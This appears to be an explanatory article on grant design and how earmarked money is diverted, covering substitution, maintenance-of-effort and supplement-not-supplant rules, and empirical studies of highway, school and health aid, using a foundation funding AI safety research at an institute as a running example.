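# General-purpose and earmarked funding: how money for a research priority such as AI safety is protected or diverted

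## Kinds of funding and the ways money leaves its purpose

The two basic ways to fund someone else's work are general-purpose funding and earmarked funding. The recipient may spend general-purpose funding on anything within its remit, but may spend earmarked funding, also known as categorical funding, only on a named, narrow purpose. Central governments pay states and cities in both ways, and research councils, foundations and companies face the same choice when they pay for research. A funder who earmarks money relies on a rule instead of trusting the recipient's judgement. Either way, the money can end up paying for something the funder did not want.

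Suppose a foundation gives an AI institute $2 million for safety research. The institute already spends $5 million a year of its own money on it, so the foundation expects the total to reach $7 million. A year later, the total is only $5.2 million. The grant's additionality, meaning the rise in total spending on the priority per unit of grant, is ten cents on the dollar. The $1.8 million shortfall could have several explanations, most of which don't involve fraud.

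Safety research here means research meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, and capability research means research meant to make them more powerful. Both use compute, the computing power needed to train, study and run AI models. An institute can move compute from one to the other much as it can move money.

### From project grants to revenue sharing

Much of the vocabulary for grants comes from public finance. The US federal government gave state and local governments an estimated $1.1 trillion in grants in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Grants to State and Local Governments* (2025). The Service sorts these grants into three general types: categorical grants, block grants and general revenue sharing. Its *Block Grants* (2022) distinguishes the types by how much control federal administrators have over who receives the money,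 how much choice the recipient has over what to do with it, and the number and detail of the conditions attached to it, such as rules on planning, accounting and performance.

The project categorical grant is the most restrictive design. A state or city competes with other eligible applicants for a federal agency's money, so the agency's administrators have a lot of say over who gets it. The winner may spend the money only on a narrowly specified activity and must meet federal standards for planning, managing and reporting the work.

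General revenue sharing is at the opposite end of the range. A formula in the legislation allots the money automatically, and the recipient may use it for any purpose that federal or state law does not expressly prohibit. The recipient has to do little more than submit periodic reports and follow ordinary government accounting. The United States ran such a programme for states from 1972 to 1980 and for local governments from 1972 to 1986.

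Block grants fall in the middle. Each pays for a broad area, such as public health, community development or law enforcement, and the recipient chooses among activities within that area. The Congressional Research Service counted 22 funded block grants in fiscal year 2022, worth about $59.1 billion, or 4.8% of federal grant aid. It is less clear whether block grants also fall in the middle on how much say administrators have over who gets the money. The Service rates that discretion as low in its text, since a formula usually allots the money, but as medium in a table that dates from 1978.

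Besides the competitive project grant, there are three other kinds of categorical grant. A formula categorical grant allots money for a narrow purpose according to factors such as population, poverty or miles driven. A formula-project grant uses a formula to divide money among the states, and local governments then compete for each state's portion. An open-end reimbursement grant has no fixed total, because the federal government repays a set proportion of whatever the recipient's programme costs. Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, works this way. The Congressional Research Service reports that it made up 56.8% of all federal grant spending on state and local governments in fiscal year 2023.

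The boundaries between these types shift. Over the years, Congress has added restrictions to some block grants until they resembled categorical grants, and it has loosened some categorical grants until they resembled block grants. Economists also draw the main distinction differently. *On the effects of intergovernmental grants* (Lago, Lago-Peñas and Martinez-Vazquez, 2024) divides grants into conditional and unconditional, and it counts block grants as conditional because a health block grant, for example, must still be spent on health.

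### How the amount is set and how narrow the purpose is

Grants differ in how they are allocated and in how narrowly they restrict spending. Either a published rule sets each recipient's amount or the funder chooses among proposals, and the recipient may spend the money on many things or only on one narrow thing. A single scale from tight to loose combines these two differences, so a formula categorical grant does not fit neatly on it. Administrators have as little say over who receives such a grant as they had under general revenue sharing, but the recipient has as little choice over its use as the winner of a project grant.

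People often treat "formula grant" as a synonym for flexible money. *Federal Grants to State and Local Governments* (Canada, 2002) notes that formula grants have a reputation for breadth, although some have narrow purposes. Narrow formula grants are not rare. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal government had 534 categorical grant programmes at the end of 1980, of which 111 distributed money by formula and 361 awarded it to projects.

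The table below gives a US programme as an example of each combination. The examples come from Canada's report and the Congressional Research Service's account of revenue sharing.

| | Narrow purpose (categorical) | Broad purpose (block or general) |
|---|---|---|
| **A formula sets the amount** | Bioterrorism Hospital Preparedness Program | General revenue sharing, 1972–1986 |
| **The funder awards money to a chosen proposal** | Wetlands Protection Development Grants | Community Development Block Grant, at the stage where states pass money on to localities |

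The hospital programme doesn't fit the usual shorthand, because a formula set how much each recipient received but the money was for one purpose, preparing hospitals for a biological attack. The Community Development Block Grant is harder to classify. The federal government divides the money among states by formula, and the states then award it to localities as project grants. The programme covers a broad area, but a town that wins an award must deliver a particular project.

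The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, classifies grants in a way that shows that last combination more clearly. In its *Classification of intergovernmental grants*, a recipient can spend a non-earmarked grant as if it were its own tax revenue, and a discretionary grant is one that the government decides on case by case rather than by rule. Both earmarked and non-earmarked grants can be either rule-based or discretionary, so a one-off grant with no restriction on its use has its own category. A foundation makes the same kind of grant when it picks one institute over its rivals and lets it spend the money freely.

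A formula stops the funder from favouring one recipient over another from year to year without changing the rule, while a narrow purpose limits how the recipient can spend the money. Under either, a legislature or board can still cut the total funding, and the recipient still decides how to spend the rest of its budget. A funder can try to influence that spending through a matching requirement, which obliges the recipient to contribute money of its own.

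### Earmarks, earmarked taxes, ring-fences and set-asides

"Earmark" covers several arrangements that protect money at different points on its way from taxpayer or donor to the people who do the work.

An earmarked grant is money given on the condition that the recipient use it only for a specific purpose. That purpose can be defined more or less narrowly. *Earmarking for Health*, a working paper on health budgets, includes a checklist item on whether the purpose is narrow enough to enforce but broad enough to leave some flexibility.

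An earmarked tax, or hypothecated tax, restricts revenue at its source, before anyone makes a grant. For example, a government may decide that the money from a tobacco tax will pay for health care. At least 80 countries earmark some revenue for health, and 54 earmark revenue from health taxes in particular, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *Should health tax revenue be earmarked?* (2026). Under what Resolve to Save Lives calls a hard earmark, the revenue goes to an autonomous fund. Under a soft earmark, the government names a purpose for the revenue but sends it through the ordinary budget process, with no firm requirement to spend it.

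A 1994 Institute for Fiscal Studies paper on British taxes makes a related distinction between strong and weak earmarking, based on whether revenue determines spending. Under strong earmarking, the service gets what the tax raises, so its funding falls when revenue falls. Under weak earmarking, the government sets the spending separately, and the label gives taxpayers a rough idea of what the service costs them. The paper also separates wide earmarks, which cover a whole spending programme, from narrow ones, which cover a single project within it.

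A ring-fence is a rule against moving a sum of money to other uses. It can apply to money from any source, including money an organisation earned itself, and it often operates inside one organisation. For example, a university that ring-fences $3 million for its library bars its own managers from spending that money elsewhere, even though it has not received an earmarked grant or levied an earmarked tax.

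A set-aside is a fixed share of a larger budget that the budget holder reserves for one purpose. It grows and shrinks with the budget, while a ring-fenced sum stays the same. If an agency with $50 million sets aside 10% for safety research, the reserve is $5 million. If the budget then falls to $30 million, the reserve falls to $3 million. A ring-fence around the original $5 million would leave it intact and push the whole cut onto other work.

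Set-asides, which reserve a minimum portion of a grant for a favoured purpose, can also restrict part of a broad grant. US legislators have often written them into block grants. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal audit office examined 11 block grants in 1995 and found that Congress had added or changed set-asides and cost ceilings 58 times in nine of them. The terms overlap here too. WHO's *Earmarking for health* defines earmarking as separating all or part of total revenue, or the revenue of a particular tax, for a designated purpose, which covers both set-asides and hypothecated taxes.

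In American politics "earmark" usually has a much narrower meaning. The House of Representatives uses the word for a provision, requested by a member of Congress, that directs a specific amount to a named entity, or to a particular state, locality or congressional district, outside any formula or competition. The Congressional Research Service's *Earmark Disclosure Rules in the House* (2026) gives the full definition and reports that party leaders in both chambers enforced a moratorium on earmarks from the 2011–2012 Congress until the 2021–2022 Congress brought them back, often under the name Community Project Funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Community Project Funding* notes that people have historically used the word for various kinds of directed spending. Under the House's definition, a new roof for one town's fire station can be an earmark, but a national wetlands grant programme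 that any eligible applicant may compete for is not. Such a programme is still categorical funding in the wider sense of a grant for a narrow purpose.

### Four routes of diversion

The institute in the opening example did $5.2 million of safety research, while the foundation expected $7 million. That same figure can come about in four different ways.

Substitution is diversion in which the recipient spends the earmark as told but cuts its own spending on the same purpose. The institute puts all $2 million of the foundation's money into safety research and lowers its own contribution from $5 million to $3.2 million. It can do this because money is fungible, so restricted dollars can replace unrestricted ones, which the institute can then spend on something else. The foundation's conditions may not cover the institute's own money. An audit of the grant would find that all of it was spent as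 required, and only a comparison with the institute's earlier budgets would reveal the cut.

In reallocation, a recipient with discretion moves the funder's money from the priority to something else. If the foundation had given its $2 million as general support, hoping but not requiring that it go to safety, the institute could have put $200,000 into safety research and $1.8 million into capability research without breaking any term of the grant. A strict earmark would rule this out, but it would also prevent the institute from moving money for good reasons.

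Relabelling diverts money by counting other work as work on the priority. The institute spends $200,000 of the grant on new safety research and $1.8 million on making its product more useful to customers, then files both under safety and reports a total of $7 million. The recipient usually does the relabelling, because it writes the report, but a funder can also relabel when it describes its own portfolio. Unlike the other routes, relabelling leaves the reported total where the funder hoped it would be, so someone has to examine the work itself to find the shortfall. Relabelling need not involve deceit, since people can disagree in good faith about whether a project makes a system safer or merely better.

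Withdrawal means that the funder itself cuts, withholds or repurposes the money. The foundation pays a first instalment of $200,000, then changes its strategy and cancels the remaining $1.8 million. The institute can do nothing about it, even though it has kept its own $5 million in place throughout. In January 2025 the Trump administration ordered a temporary freeze on federal grant funding, which the Congressional Research Service mentions among recent disputes over grants. The British government earmarked the revenue of its levy on sugary soft drinks for programmes against childhood obesity and later, according to the Social Market Foundation, absorbed it into general taxation. Drinks companies went on paying the levy, but the revenue no longer had a designated use.

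## Substitution: how an earmark frees the recipient's own money

A recipient can substitute an earmark for its own money without meaning to divert anything. Suppose the AI institute has a budget of $50 million and always spends a tenth of its total budget on safety research. The foundation's $2 million raises the total to $52 million, and a tenth of that is $5.2 million, so the institute needs to add only $3.2 million of its own.

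Because money is fungible, how much an earmark adds to spending on a priority depends on what the recipient would have spent on that priority without the earmark. The same is true of compute when a company's teams share a pool of it.

### When an earmark binds

Economists analyze this with a budget constraint, which shows what the recipient can afford. For example, a recipient might have 100 and spend a tenth of its total on the priority. Without a grant, it would spend 10 on the priority and 90 on everything else.

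A general grant of 8 raises the recipient's budget from 100 to 108, so it spends 10.8 on the priority. An earmark of 8 has the same effect, because the recipient must spend at least 8 on the priority but already wants to spend 10.8. It spends the earmark, adds 2.8 of its own money, and moves the other 7.2 of the 10 it used to spend on the priority to something else. Spending on the priority therefore rises by only 0.8.

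An earmark of 20, by contrast, binds, meaning that it makes the recipient spend more on the priority than it would if the same money came without conditions. With a total of 120, the recipient would choose to spend 12 on the priority, but the condition forces it to spend 20. The recipient withdraws the 10 of its own money that it had been spending on the priority, so total spending on the priority rises from 10 to 20, and half of the grant is additional.

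In general, let M be the recipient's own resources, A the earmark, and s the share of its total that the recipient wants to spend on the priority. The earmark binds when A > s(M + A), or equivalently when A > sM/(1 − s). If M is 100 and s is a tenth, the threshold is about 11.1. An earmark of 11 is more than the 10 the recipient currently spends on the priority, but it still doesn't bind, because the grant raises the recipient's total to 111, and it would want to spend 11.1 of that on the priority.

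Below the threshold, additionality equals s, here ten cents on the dollar. Above the threshold it equals 1 − sM/A, which gives 50 cents for an earmark of 20 and 75 cents for an earmark of 40. It approaches a full dollar as the earmark grows, but reaches it only if the recipient would have spent none of its own money on the priority, because otherwise the recipient can withdraw what it used to spend.

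The same reasoning applies to a government that raises taxes. Knight (2000), in *The Flypaper Effect Unstuck*, sets out a model in which a state divides its residents' income and its federal grants between public services and private consumption. When the earmark does not bind, the state's spending on public services is

βA + βM + (1 − β)Pµ,

where A is the grant, M is the residents' combined income, P is the price of public services, µ is the minimum quantity of services that residents insist on, and β is the share of any extra resources that goes to services. The grant and the income carry the same multiplier, β. A dollar of grant should therefore raise public spending by exactly as much as a dollar of extra private income, and the state should pass the rest of the grant to its residents by cutting taxes. Economists call the resulting fall in the state's own contribution crowd-out. David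 Bradford and Wallace Oates derived the equivalence in 1971, and most later research on grants tests it.

### Matching grants

A funder can also pay a recipient in proportion to what the recipient spends on the priority. Under a one-for-one match, the funder adds one unit for each unit of its own money the recipient spends, which halves the price of the priority to the recipient. If the recipient still spends a tenth of its own 100 on the priority, the funder adds 10 to the recipient's 10. The priority receives 20, the same as under the earmark of 20, but the funder pays half as much.

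| Funding | Spending on the priority | Spending on everything else | Cost to the funder | Additional spending per unit of grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 0 | – |
| General grant of 8 | 10.8 | 97.2 | 8 | 0.10 |
| Earmark of 8 | 10.8 | 97.2 | 8 | 0.10 |
| Earmark of 20 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 0.50 |
| One-for-one match | 20 | 90 | 10 | 1.00 |

The match does better because the recipient loses matching money whenever it withdraws its own. But its success depends on how the recipient responds to a lower price. A recipient that wants 10 spent on the priority, whatever the price, would put in 5, collect 5 from the funder and spend its other 5 elsewhere, so the match would add nothing.

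A cap on the match can also remove the price effect. If the funder stops matching after 4, a recipient that spends more than 4 of its own pays full price for each further unit, and the match becomes a lump sum of 4. In the example, total spending on the priority then rises only to 10.4. The US federal government similarly pays 90% of the cost of interstate highway projects and usually 80% of other highway projects, but only up to a cap for each state. Knight finds that nearly all states appear to have spent past their caps between 1983 and 1997, so the aid worked like a lump sum.

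Some funders set a minimum contribution instead. In an interview for *Development partner influence on domestic health financing contributions in Senegal*, a donor described a rule that the government must put in at least 25% of what the donor provides. Applied to the earmark of 8, that rule would require 2 from the recipient, less than the 2.8 it already contributes. A recipient can meet such a requirement with money it was going to spend anyway.

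### The flypaper effect

For decades, the evidence seemed to contradict the model. A 1995 review by James Hines and Richard Thaler, summarised in Gordon's *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending* (2003), found that when a government's tax base grows, it spends only about 5 to 10% of the additional potential revenue. The model implies that a dollar of grant should likewise add only about 5 to 10 cents to spending on the targeted programme. But Gordon reports estimates ranging from 25 cents to a full dollar, with most near the top of that range. The economist Arthur Okun named this the flypaper effect, because money "sticks where it hits", in response to work by his colleague Edward Gramlich.

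One group of explanations concerns how governments behave. Voters may not know how large a grant is, and officials who want bigger budgets can then spend all of it instead of cutting taxes. Filimon, Romer and Rosenthal, whose 1982 study Knight describes, found that this kind of fiscal illusion raised school spending in Oregon districts by about a dollar for each dollar of grant money. If they are right, the model fails because it treats a government and its residents as a single decision-maker.

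Other economists attribute the flypaper effect to how it was measured. Some of the grants in these studies were open-ended matches, which lower the price of a service and should stimulate more spending than a lump sum. Robert Moffitt found in 1984 that the effect disappeared from a US welfare programme once he accounted for those prices. Even a project grant can contain a hidden match if the agency prefers applicants who promise more of their own money, as Howard Chernick argued about federal water and sewer grants. Bruce Hamilton pointed to a bias in the comparison with private income. Rich places may need to spend less to get the same school results, so a study that ignores this difference will underestimate how much income adds to public spending.

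### Highway grants

Knight's explanation is that states that want more roads also get more federal road money. His example is the Big Dig, the project to put an elevated highway in Boston underground. Massachusetts conceived the plan in 1983, and House Speaker Tip O'Neill, a Massachusetts Democrat, secured federal funds for it in 1985. Between 1991 and 1998 the state spent $6 billion on the project, more than on all its other highways combined. Federal grants and state highway spending rose together, with a correlation of 0.94. Both rose because the state wanted the project, although the pattern looks like a flypaper effect.

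To separate the two explanations, Knight studied 47 states from 1983 to 1997 and looked for changes in grants that were unrelated to a state's demand for roads. He used the political power of each state's members of Congress, measured by how many sat on the committees that authorise transport money, how many belonged to the majority party, and how long they had served. If political power affects highway spending only through the grants it brings in, this method isolates the effect of the grants.

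In a simple regression, each dollar of grant money was associated with more than a dollar of highway spending. Controlling for each state's characteristics reduced the figure to about a dollar. When Knight used the political measures, it fell to 12 cents, statistically indistinguishable from the 1 cent he found for a dollar of private income. States seem to have used most of the grants to cut their own taxes. *Endogenous Federal Grants and Crowd-out of State Government Spending* (Knight 2002), the published version, also concludes that earlier studies were biased against finding crowd-out.

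The working paper's 12-cent estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 42 cents and a 95% range from about minus 70 to plus 94 cents. That range excludes a full dollar but is consistent with widely varying degrees of partial crowd-out. The political measures predict grants only weakly, and those for the House of Representatives have the wrong sign, since states with more powerful House members received less. Knight also worried that senators from states that favor road spending might seek seats on the transport committee. When he left out the committee measure, the estimate rose and he could no longer statistically rule out a full dollar. His study gives good reason to distrust the older flypaper estimates, but it doesn't establish that substitution is nearly complete.

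### School aid over three years

Gordon used a cleaner source of variation. Title I, the largest federal programme for elementary and secondary schools when she wrote, pays school districts to provide extra teaching for educationally disadvantaged children. A district's grant depends largely on how many poor children it has, and that number also affects what the district and its state can spend. But until the late 1990s, the government took the number from the census held every ten years. When the 1990 counts replaced the 1980 counts, some districts' grants changed sharply between the 1992 and 1993 school years, even though actual poverty had barely changed between those years.

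Gordon followed about 7,000 districts, roughly half of which stood to gain from the new counts. In the first year, an extra dollar of Title I raised a district's total revenue by 98 cents and its spending on teaching by $1.40. Districts partly paid for this by cutting 43 cents from support services such as transport and maintenance. After two years, local revenue had fallen by 95 cents for each extra dollar of Title I, and total revenue was up by only 54 cents. After three years, local revenue was down by $1.21. Total revenue was 4 cents lower than it would have been without the extra dollar, and spending on teaching was 12 cents higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

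A one-year study of the same grants would therefore have found a strong flypaper effect. The law's maintenance-of-effort rule did not stop the decline, because it let state and local revenue fall by up to 10% in a year, more than enough to offset any new Title I money.

Gordon cautions against reading much into the exact coefficients, since their standard errors are large. In the years before the change, local revenue had also been rising faster in the districts that were about to gain, by 78 cents per dollar of the coming grant. She argues that the later fall overwhelmed this trend and so cannot be a continuation of it, but part of the fall could still be a return to normal after an unusually good year.

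Many evaluations of Title I found that the programme did little for pupils' achievement. But if the three-year result is right, the pupils may have received few extra resources, as Gordon points out. In that case, the evaluations provide little evidence about whether the services work.

Other studies of Title I found that more of the grant became additional spending. Martin Feldstein's 1978 comparison of districts in a single period estimated that total spending rose by about 80 cents per dollar of grant. *Local Responses to Federal Grants* (Cascio, Gordon and Reber, 2013) examined the programme's introduction in the South after 1965 and found an increase of 50 cents per dollar in the average district, with larger increases where districts were less able to offset the grant by cutting local taxes. An earlier version, *Federal Aid and Equality of Educational Opportunity*, put the average at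 46 cents and found that spending rose nearly dollar for dollar in districts that had little room to cut local taxes.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The 1965 programme brought a lot of new money to poor districts, some of which had little of their own to withdraw. The 1993 change slightly adjusted grants that had long been part of districts' budgets, and Title I provided only about 2% of the average district's spending at the time. Local governments could offset such adjustments fairly easily.

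### Lottery money for schools

Lotteries allow a comparison of earmarked and general money from the same source. *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (Evans and Zhang, 2007) uses data on US states over time. Of the 38 states with lotteries, 16 earmarked the profits for primary and secondary schools, while others put them into the general fund. School spending generally far exceeds lottery profits, so the earmark shouldn't constrain it, and the model predicts that the earmark will make no difference.

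Earmarking does seem to make a difference. Evans and Zhang found that 50 to 70 cents of each earmarked lottery dollar reached local school districts, compared with about 30 cents where lottery profits went into the general fund. The districts spent at least 80% of what they received on schools. *Does Earmarking Matter*, another study of state lotteries, found that an earmarked dollar raised education spending by about 36 cents more than a lottery dollar without an earmark.

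The label therefore seems to affect spending even when the recipient could legally and easily offset the earmark. Perhaps legislators find it awkward to cut school budgets soon after promising lottery money to schools. But Knight's objection applies here too, because states choose whether to earmark, and those that do may already be more inclined to spend on schools. Even if the earmark causes the whole difference, a substantial part of each earmarked dollar replaces money that schools would have received anyway.

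### Health aid to governments

Substitution matters more in foreign aid, where donors give money for health to governments that also fund health care from taxes. In *Public financing of health in developing countries*, Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010) examined 111 countries from 1995 to 2006. They estimated each government's own health spending by subtracting the aid given to the government from the total reported to the World Health Organization or the International Monetary Fund. They then tested how this spending changed with aid, controlling for national income, government size, debt relief and HIV prevalence.

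For each dollar of health aid a government received, it spent 46 cents less of its own money on health in the WHO data and 43 cents less in the IMF data. Correcting for how spending adjusts over time raised these figures to $1.14 and $1.01. Even at the lowest estimate, donors would have to give $1.75 to raise public health spending by a dollar. This is probably because finance ministries cut the health ministry's budget when they see aid coming in. By contrast, each dollar of aid to non-governmental organisations went with an increase of 58 cents or more in the government's own health spending, although Lu and colleagues could not say why.

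The data are poor. WHO figures were missing for 35% of country-years and IMF figures for 25%, so Lu and colleagues filled the gaps statistically, and the two sources had a correlation of only 0.65. Subtracting aid from reported spending can also make a reporting error look like substitution. If a government spends 50 of its own money on health, receives 10 in aid and wrongly leaves the aid out of its reported total, subtracting 10 from the reported 50 makes it look as if the government spent only 40. Lu and colleagues recognise that some governments may report in this way, but they don't know how many.

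In May 2012, a re-analysis by Batniji and Bendavid in *PLoS Medicine* concluded that outliers drove the result, but they withdrew it within weeks. They explained in *Retraction* (2012) that they had described a regression that controls for fixed differences between countries but printed the results of one that does not. When they ran the regression they had described, the effect was similar in size and significance to the original.

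A different criticism, about causation, still stands. In the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012), David Roodman accepts that aid and domestic health spending may be negatively correlated but disputes that aid causes governments to spend less. Donors may instead give more to countries whose governments spend little on health. Lu and colleagues used a statistical method meant to rule this out, which includes a test of its own assumptions. The test is less able to detect violations when the method uses too many instruments, which are variables that stand in for outside influences on aid. When Roodman used fewer instruments, the analysis began to fail the test. He also doubts that substitution could be complete, since that would mean that PEPFAR, the large American HIV programme, had not put any extra patients on treatment.

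The original group defended the 46-cent estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 24 to 67 cents, in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, 2013). The group maintains that displacement occurs on average but acknowledges that its extent may vary between countries and over time. An earlier study by Farag and colleagues found a much smaller effect in low-income countries, 14 cents per dollar.

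More recent data also point to a smaller effect. Federspiel and Borghi (2026), in *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, studied 105 low- and middle-income countries from 2005 to 2019. Health aid that passed through the public sector was associated with modest reductions in both governments' own health spending and patients' out-of-pocket payments. They conclude that donors need to worry less about fungibility than earlier work suggested. Because these results are associations, they do not settle Roodman's question about cause and effect. The evidence as a whole makes some substitution likely when aid goes through governments, but does not support a single estimate of its size.

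Substitution isn't necessarily waste from the recipient's point of view, since the money a health ministry loses may pay for schools or clean water. *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (Batniji and Bendavid, 2013) cites a study in which aid that stayed in its intended sector did no more for growth or infant mortality than aid that governments had displaced. But benefits in other sectors matter little to a funder that cares about one priority.

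### What makes substitution high or low

The size of the earmark relative to existing spending matters most in the model, and the evidence is broadly consistent with this. Small changes to Title I grants produced no measurable increase in school spending after three years, while the much larger change in 1965 raised it by about half of the grant money. Health aid was large in absolute terms, but governments were spending plenty of their own money on health, which the aid could replace. Lu and colleagues estimate that in low-income sub-Saharan Africa in 2006, governments' own health spending was at least twice the aid they received.

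A funder can make an earmark large relative to existing spending by defining its purpose more narrowly, but this may only move the substitution to other projects. Suppose the institute spends $500,000 of its $5 million safety budget on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, and the foundation earmarks its $2 million for that alone. Even if the institute withdraws its own $500,000, interpretability spending rises to $2 million. But if the institute regards its safety projects as interchangeable, it can cut spending on the others from $4.5 million to $3.2 million. Each dollar of the grant then adds 75 cents to interpretability but only ten cents to safety research as a whole. Something similar may have happened in American universities. *Supplement or Supplant* (Bell, Wehde and Wiens-Strucky, 2020) found that lottery earmarks for higher education were associated with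 a 135% increase in merit-based financial aid and a 12% decrease in need-based aid.

Substitution also depends on whether the recipient already pays for the activity. Batniji and Bendavid suggest that governments are more likely to displace aid for things they previously funded themselves than aid that extends an existing programme. They cite a study of Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand in which governments increased their own HIV spending as donors gave more. This is still a hypothesis about health aid, but it agrees with the results from southern school districts that had little local money to withdraw.

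Several of the studies that Federspiel and Borghi review find displacement only when health aid passes through the recipient government. A finance ministry can see and predict such aid and adjust its own budget in response. This is harder when the money goes straight to outside organisations.

Substitution can also grow with time, as the Title I results show. A recipient may be unable to change its budget in the year a grant arrives, so a funder who checks after twelve months may see spending up by the full amount of the grant, an increase that later disappears. Lu and colleagues also warn that governments that cut their own health spending when aid arrived might not restore it when aid falls. A temporary earmark could then leave the priority with less money than it had before the grant.

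## Rules that hold earmarked money to its purpose

A funder who expects substitution can attach rules to an earmark. Some rules cover only the grant, while others also restrict what the recipient does with its own money. The earlier example can be used to compare them. The recipient has 100, spends 10 of it on the priority and receives an earmark of 8, which by itself raises spending on the priority by only 0.8.

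### Separate accounts and audit

The simplest rule requires the recipient to record the grant separately from its other money and to let an auditor trace how the grant was spent. The recipient gives the grant its own account or accounting code, charges the grant's costs to it, and keeps the invoices and payroll records that support each charge.

Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the US block grant to states for low-income families with children, illustrates what this involves. For *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed officials in eight states. In seven of them, staff check invoices from other agencies or contractors before reimbursing them. Five of the eight states tag their spending with codes that match the categories on the federal reporting form. Illinois also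 makes agencies certify their figures every quarter and tests a random selection of expenses.

Tracing blocks reallocation, because a recipient would have to falsify its records to charge unrelated work to the grant. But it does not prevent substitution, because the audit covers only the grant.

Auditors can catch some relabelling, but only if the funder defined the purpose precisely and the recipient describes its work in detail. States that put TANF spending into certain categories, including a catch-all "other", must explain in writing what they bought and for whom. By March 2024, seven of the 31 states that owed an explanation for fiscal year 2022 had not submitted a complete one. GAO also found little information in the reports about subgrantees, the organisations states pass the money to. Federal officials have limited power to ask for more. According to the Congressional Research Service's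 *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant* (2026), the statute bars them from regulating states' conduct except where it expressly allows them to.

### Maintenance of effort

To stop substitution, the funder has to restrict how the recipient uses its own money. A maintenance-of-effort rule requires the recipient to keep its own spending on the priority at or above its level in a base year, and to show this by comparing its accounts for the two periods. In the example, the recipient must keep spending its own 10, so total spending is at least 18. Additionality rises from ten cents to a full dollar for each dollar granted.

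That protection weakens as the recipient grows. If its own budget rises to 150 and it still wants to spend a tenth on the priority, it would have spent 15 without the grant. The rule still requires only 10 of its own money, so it can add the earmarked 8 and spend only 18 in total, which means the grant adds only 3. When the recipient's budget reaches 172, it would choose to spend 18 of its combined 180 even without the rule, so the floor has no effect. A recipient that grows by 20% a year reaches that point in three years.

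A spending floor set as a share of the recipient's budget rises as that budget grows. If the recipient must spend a tenth of its own budget on the priority, it contributes 15 when that budget is 150, and total spending on the priority is 23.

| Recipient's own budget | Spending without the grant | Total with a floor of 10 | Extra bought by the 8 | Total with a floor of 10% | Extra bought by the 8 |
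|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 8 |
| 100 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| 120 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 20 | 8 |
| 150 | 15 | 18 | 3 | 23 | 8 |
| 200 | 20 | 20.8 | 0.8 | 28 | 8 |

If a recipient wants to spend a share s of its budget on the priority, and its budget was M₀ when the funder set the floor and is M now, each unit of an earmark A adds 1 − s(M − M₀)/A to spending on the priority for as long as the floor binds. A small earmark therefore loses its effect faster than a large one as the budget grows. With s = 0.1, budget growth of 50 removes five-eighths of the effect of an earmark of 8, but only an eighth of the effect of an earmark of 40.

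A funder should therefore set the floor as a share of the budget if the recipient is growing fast, but a fixed amount protects the priority better if the recipient may shrink, as the first row of the table shows. A funder unsure which to expect can require whichever is higher. If the floor is a share, the funder also needs to define the budget it applies to, because a recipient can lower its obligation by moving a growing business into a subsidiary whose revenue does not count.

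The base year also matters. The Title I rule for school aid applies its 10% allowance to the previous year's spending. Under such a rule, the recipient in the example could cut its own contribution from 10 to 9, then 8.1, then 7.3 without violating it. A floor based on last year's spending also discourages a recipient from spending more in a good year, because that raises the next year's floor.

### Supplement, not supplant

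A supplement-not-supplant rule forbids the recipient from using the grant to replace money it would otherwise have spent. In principle this works better than a fixed floor. A recipient whose budget has grown to 150 would have spent 15 unaided, so it must still spend 15 of its own money, and the whole earmark is additional. But nobody can observe what the recipient would have spent, so the rule's effectiveness depends on how well a test can estimate it.

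Before the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, Title I auditors looked at individual costs. They presumed that a school district was supplanting if it used Title I money for something the law already required it to provide, something it had covered with state or local money the year before, or a service it funded for other pupils from state or local money. The district could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that it would otherwise have had to cut the service.

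An auditor could therefore question a district that moved a reading teacher's salary from the local budget to Title I. It was much harder to catch a district that hired a new reading teacher with Title I money and left a different local post vacant. The test also gave schools a reason to prefer services they could easily document as extra, such as separate lessons outside the classroom, whether or not these helped pupils most.

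The 2015 act requires a district to show that its method of dividing state and local money gives each Title I school all it would receive if it were not in the programme. The district no longer has to prove that each cost is extra. The Oregon Department of Education tells districts to keep a record of the method and the calculations they made to apply it, which takes far less paperwork than justifying every teacher and textbook.

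But the new test has a large gap, because it checks only how a district divides state and local money among its schools, not how much it raises. Suppose a district splits $10 million of state and local money evenly between two schools of equal size, and one of them then receives $500,000 from Title I. If the district responds by giving that school $4.5 million and the other $5.5 million, it fails the test. If it instead lowers local taxes by $500,000 and splits the remaining $9.5 million evenly, it passes. The Title I school is then $250,000 better off and the other school $250,000 worse off, while total spending is the same as before the grant. The 5% cut in state and local money is also within the 10% that the maintenance-of-effort rule allows. This is the kind of substitution that Gordon found.

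A district can apply the same staffing rule to every school and still give some schools less money. If every school gets one teacher for every 20 pupils, a school staffed mainly by new teachers on low salaries receives less. The Department of Education's *Title I—Improving the Academic Achievement of the Disadvantaged* (2016) proposed regulations to implement the new test, but the department later withdrew them.

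### Matching requirements and transfer limits

A matching requirement also sets a minimum for the recipient's own spending. If the funder in the example requires a one-for-one match, the recipient must contribute 8. It could cut its own spending from 10 to 8 but no further, so the total is 16 and the grant adds 75 cents of spending per dollar. Like a floor in money, the requirement has less effect as the recipient's budget grows. At a budget of 150, total spending is still 16, only 1 more than the recipient would have spent without the grant.

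A recipient proves its matching contribution from its own accounts, and the funder has to check that the recipient has not pledged the same money elsewhere. Otherwise one contribution can satisfy two funders. Under TANF's spending requirement, states cannot count money they already use to match federal Medicaid funds, but they can count some child care spending towards two programmes at once.

Caps on transfers between budget lines limit how much money a recipient can reallocate. The recipient reports each transfer, and the funder checks the total against the cap. A state may move up to 30% of its federal TANF grant into block grants for child care and social services, with no more than 10% of the TANF grant going to social services. GAO reports that 41 states and the District of Columbia moved $2.1 billion in fiscal year 2022, and that Massachusetts has traditionally moved the maximum.

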